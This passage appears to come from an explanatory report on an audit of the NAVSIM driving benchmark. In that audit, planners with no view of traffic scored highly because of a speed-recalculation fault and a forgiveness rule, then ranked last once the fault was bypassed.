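Scores meant to measure safety can also fail to reflect whether a planner accounts for traffic. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) audited NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates planned paths in recorded scenes and scores them out of 100. They added two planners that receive no information about other road users. One drives straight ahead, and the other follows the route on a map.

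| Planner | Original score | Score with the fault bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, straight ahead | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Blind, follows the route | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Recorded human driver | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed, which reacts to traffic | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The blind planners won because of a numerical fault and a forgiveness rule. Before simulating a path, the scorer recalculates the car's speed from the path's points. With certain versions of the underlying software, this calculation produced large errors. In one example, it gave a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s, and simulated cars often ended up kilometres from the road. The scorer processed the human driver's path in the same way, so that path failed too. Under the forgiveness rule, a planner automatically passes any check that the human driver fails. In nearly every scene, this cancelled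 the checks for staying on the road, driving in the right direction and keeping to the lane. The collision checks still applied, but a car far from the road rarely fails them.

Both blind planners came last once Wei and colleagues bypassed the fault, so the audit is not evidence that blind driving works. It also did not test language models or use the path error that Liao and colleagues measured. But Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which planners with little or no perception seemed competitive on nuScenes, the source of the RoboDriveVLM images. They recommend running a blind planner alongside the others, so that it is easy to spot when their scores don't differ. The number of published NAVSIM results that the fault affected is unknown, because researchers rarely report which versions of the numerical software they used.
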